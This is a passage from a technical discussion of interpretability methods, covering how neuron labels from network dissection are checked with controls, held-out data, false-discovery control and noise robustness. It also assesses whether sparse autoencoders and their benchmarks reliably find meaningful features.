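A control repeats a test with something that shouldn't pass, such as the random units in the repair of flawed pictures or the untrained navigation networks. A network early in its training can serve the same purpose. When Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNet at different points in training, object and part units began to appear only after about 10,000 steps. They also found almost no colour units in a network trained to colour greyscale pictures. Both results suggest that the labels reflect what a network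 has learned and not just how the procedure works.

Another safeguard is to choose a label on one set of inputs and score it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of texts seemed to do something completely different in another. New test pictures are easy to make with a generator, since it only needs new random numbers. Testing an agent requires new levels or starting positions, and preferably some states that it wouldn't reach by itself.

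Held-out pictures don't help if two things appear together in those as well. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit that responds to cartons but may get the label "cat", because cats often sit in them. For each picture that strongly activates a unit, they find the most similar picture on which the unit's value is below its average. A cat without a carton would be one example. They then represent each picture as a list of numbers, φ, using a model that places similar pictures and texts close together, and remove part of what the two pictures share:

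$$v = \phi^{+} - \gamma\,\langle \phi^{+}, \phi^{-} \rangle\, \phi^{-}$$

The plus sign marks the activating picture and the minus sign the contrasting one. The angle brackets denote their similarity, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of what they share is removed. As a simplified example, suppose φ⁺ is 0.6 for "carton" and 0.8 for "cat", while φ⁻ is 0 for "carton" and 1 for "cat". The unit is labelled "cat" if γ = 0, but "carton" if γ = 1, because the "cat" part is then removed completely. In practice the concepts overlap, so a large γ can also remove part of the right concept.

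Bouanani and colleagues report better labels than earlier methods, including for a network that classifies skin lesions. Two of their three measures, the average value on generated pictures and an AUC, tend to favour narrow labels. The third, a correlation on real pictures, is better evidence. Testing labels on generated inputs also suits agents, because a simulator can produce two states that differ only in the position of the cheese.

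### Too many comparisons

Dissecting a layer of 512 units with a dictionary of 1,825 concepts takes 934,400 comparisons, and some will produce matches by chance. Statisticians deal with this by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted matches that are false. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled this rate when testing which sparse features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, help distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones.

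The method gives every feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the reviews. A classifier receives both, and W_j is the weight it gives feature j minus the weight it gives the copy, ignoring signs. A useless feature is as likely to fall below its copy as above it, so the number of strongly negative W values estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method accepts features with W_j of at least t, where t is the lowest threshold that satisfies

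$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With q at 10%, Enkhbayar accepted 129 of the 512 most active features. The paper concludes that the other 75% don't carry information about sentiment, but some of them may, because the method limits false acceptances and not false rejections. The limit on false acceptances depends on how well the copies imitate real features. The copies come from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for features that are usually zero.

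The test checks whether a feature is related to a task, but the same reasoning applies to checking whether its label is right. Ahmed and colleagues used a simpler version when they shuffled their concept labels. Researchers could do the same in dissection by pairing each generated picture's unit values with the outlines from a different picture and counting how many units still pass the cut-off.

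### Labels that change with a little noise

A label can also be unstable. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the pictures used to label a VGG-16 scene classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 5 of the usual 255 brightness levels. This noise changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. MILAN's written descriptions also changed more in deep layers than in early ones.

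Deliberate changes were more effective. Srivastava and colleagues could change the labels of more than 80% of units by altering fewer than 10% of the pictures in ways people can't see. They changed one unit's label from buses to beds.

A label is the concept with the highest score, so if "sofa" scores 0.101 and "armchair" 0.100, a tiny change can swap them. The unit's own values also change when the pictures do, so part of the instability comes from the network. For these reasons, the 28% doesn't mean that 28% of the original labels were wrong. Still, a label that depends on such a small margin deserves less confidence, and publishing the runner-up's score would show which labels do. A generator has no input pictures to add noise to, but researchers can repeat the dissection with new random numbers and see which labels stay the same.

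### The case for single units

All these checks assume that a single unit is the right thing to label. The main evidence for this assumption is the rotation experiment on AlexNet, in which randomly rotating a layer's axes removed 80% of the matched concepts. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of matches fell further as the rotation increased.

Some layers have no special axes, as the Sokoban network shows. Its first two layers only multiply and add, with nothing in between. If the weights of the first layer are E and those of the layer that receives its output are W, then for any rotation Q

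$$W E = (W Q^{\top})(Q E)$$

The rotation changes every channel in between but leaves the output the same, so a label for any one of those channels would be arbitrary. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* therefore interprets the combined weights instead of labelling these channels. In most networks, each unit's value passes separately through a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. A rotation would then generally change the output, which can lead training to align concepts with individual units.

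Training doesn't always align a network's units with human concepts. Bau and colleagues found far fewer units that matched concepts in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values, than in the standard version. They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. The batch-normalised network was still slightly more accurate, at 50.5% compared with 50.0%. So a network can work equally well with units that are harder to name, and researchers have to measure the alignment separately for each network.

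### Several concepts in one unit, several units for one concept

Polysemantic units are the usual argument against labelling single units. Bau and colleagues found one unit in a GoogLeNet classifier that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The first could have the single label "four-legged animal". The second might detect smooth white shapes, or it might detect two unrelated things. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly on which words are available.

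Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic unit as one that is active for any of several concepts. If a unit is active for both horses and dogs, the label "horse" is too narrow, and "horse or dog" is correct. This answers the objection that such units can't have correct labels. But if the concepts are unrelated, we can't tell from even a correct list which of them activated the unit on a given occasion, and ablating the unit affects how the model handles all of them.

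The opposite problem is redundancy, where several units represent the same concept. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues note in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) that neurons can be both polysemantic and redundant, and that directions may be less prone to either problem. Their method takes the examples that activate a unit most strongly and represents the unit by their average position in a space shared by pictures and text. If a unit has two unrelated meanings, this average may lie between them and match neither.

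When several units represent the same concept, each unit's label can be right even if removing any one of them has little effect. Researchers can label and ablate such units as a group, as they did with the 20 tree units. This doesn't help if a concept has no group of its own. In the agent that collected several keys, for example, the same channels served every target, and only their activation levels differed.

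### Whether sparse features solve the problem

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings that units mix together. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They made each vector of 100 numbers by adding about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. They then trained four types of autoencoder to recover the directions, giving each the correct number of features.

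When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were mostly the most common ones. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. If the same thing happens with agents, it would be a serious problem, because events such as a fatal accident are rare in their recordings.

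Nobody knows the right directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with baselines in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on changing one fact without disturbing others.

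Defenders of sparse features have a good reply, because the closest matches mostly came from a baseline that wasn't very random. It let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction v could therefore become

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

where r is the random start and t is any direction at right angles to it. The similarity of v to a useful direction t is then 0.6, while two random directions in this layer of 2,304 units typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Even then, the autoencoder could learn when to activate each feature.

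The critics' point about the scores still holds despite this reply. The version with fixed directions predicted concepts from one feature as well as the normal version did, and both scored 0.70 in one comparison. The interpretability score is also a weak test. A language model reads a feature's description and guesses which of 100 texts activate the feature, 50 of which do. This is a form of balanced accuracy, which Oikarinen and colleagues found can't detect labels that are too broad. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

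### Benchmarks that rank autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for language models. Two of them remove selected features and check whether a classifier loses only the information it should. At some settings, scores on both got worse as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data, one of the two ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

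The most reliable test predicts concepts from a few features. It uses 113 datasets, up from 5 in an older version, but it still separated similar autoencoders poorly. Chanin trained four variants three times each. Only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction.

A test can rank autoencoders in roughly the right order even if they all get similar scores, so this is consistent with the finding that near-random features score almost as well. On the artificial data, nearly every autoencoder predicted single concepts with over 99% accuracy from 16 features, though the autoencoders differed widely in how closely their features matched the true directions.

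Chanin also cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, so a sparse feature may exist in only one autoencoder. Single units have an advantage here, because everyone who dissects a given trained network examines the same units.

Supporters of sparse features can reply that a feature can have a correct label without being unique. The labels on OpenVLA's movement features still fit in new episodes, and most of the features produced the named movement when forced on. These results are better evidence for those labels than any average benchmark score, because they test each label directly.

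Researchers could test whether learning the directions matters by training a second autoencoder on the same robot policy with its directions fixed at random, then repeating the naming and the interventions. If as many features passed, the success would be due to the large number of candidates rather than the learned directions. The individual labels could still be right, but they would no longer be evidence that the autoencoder had found how the network itself divides its calculation.
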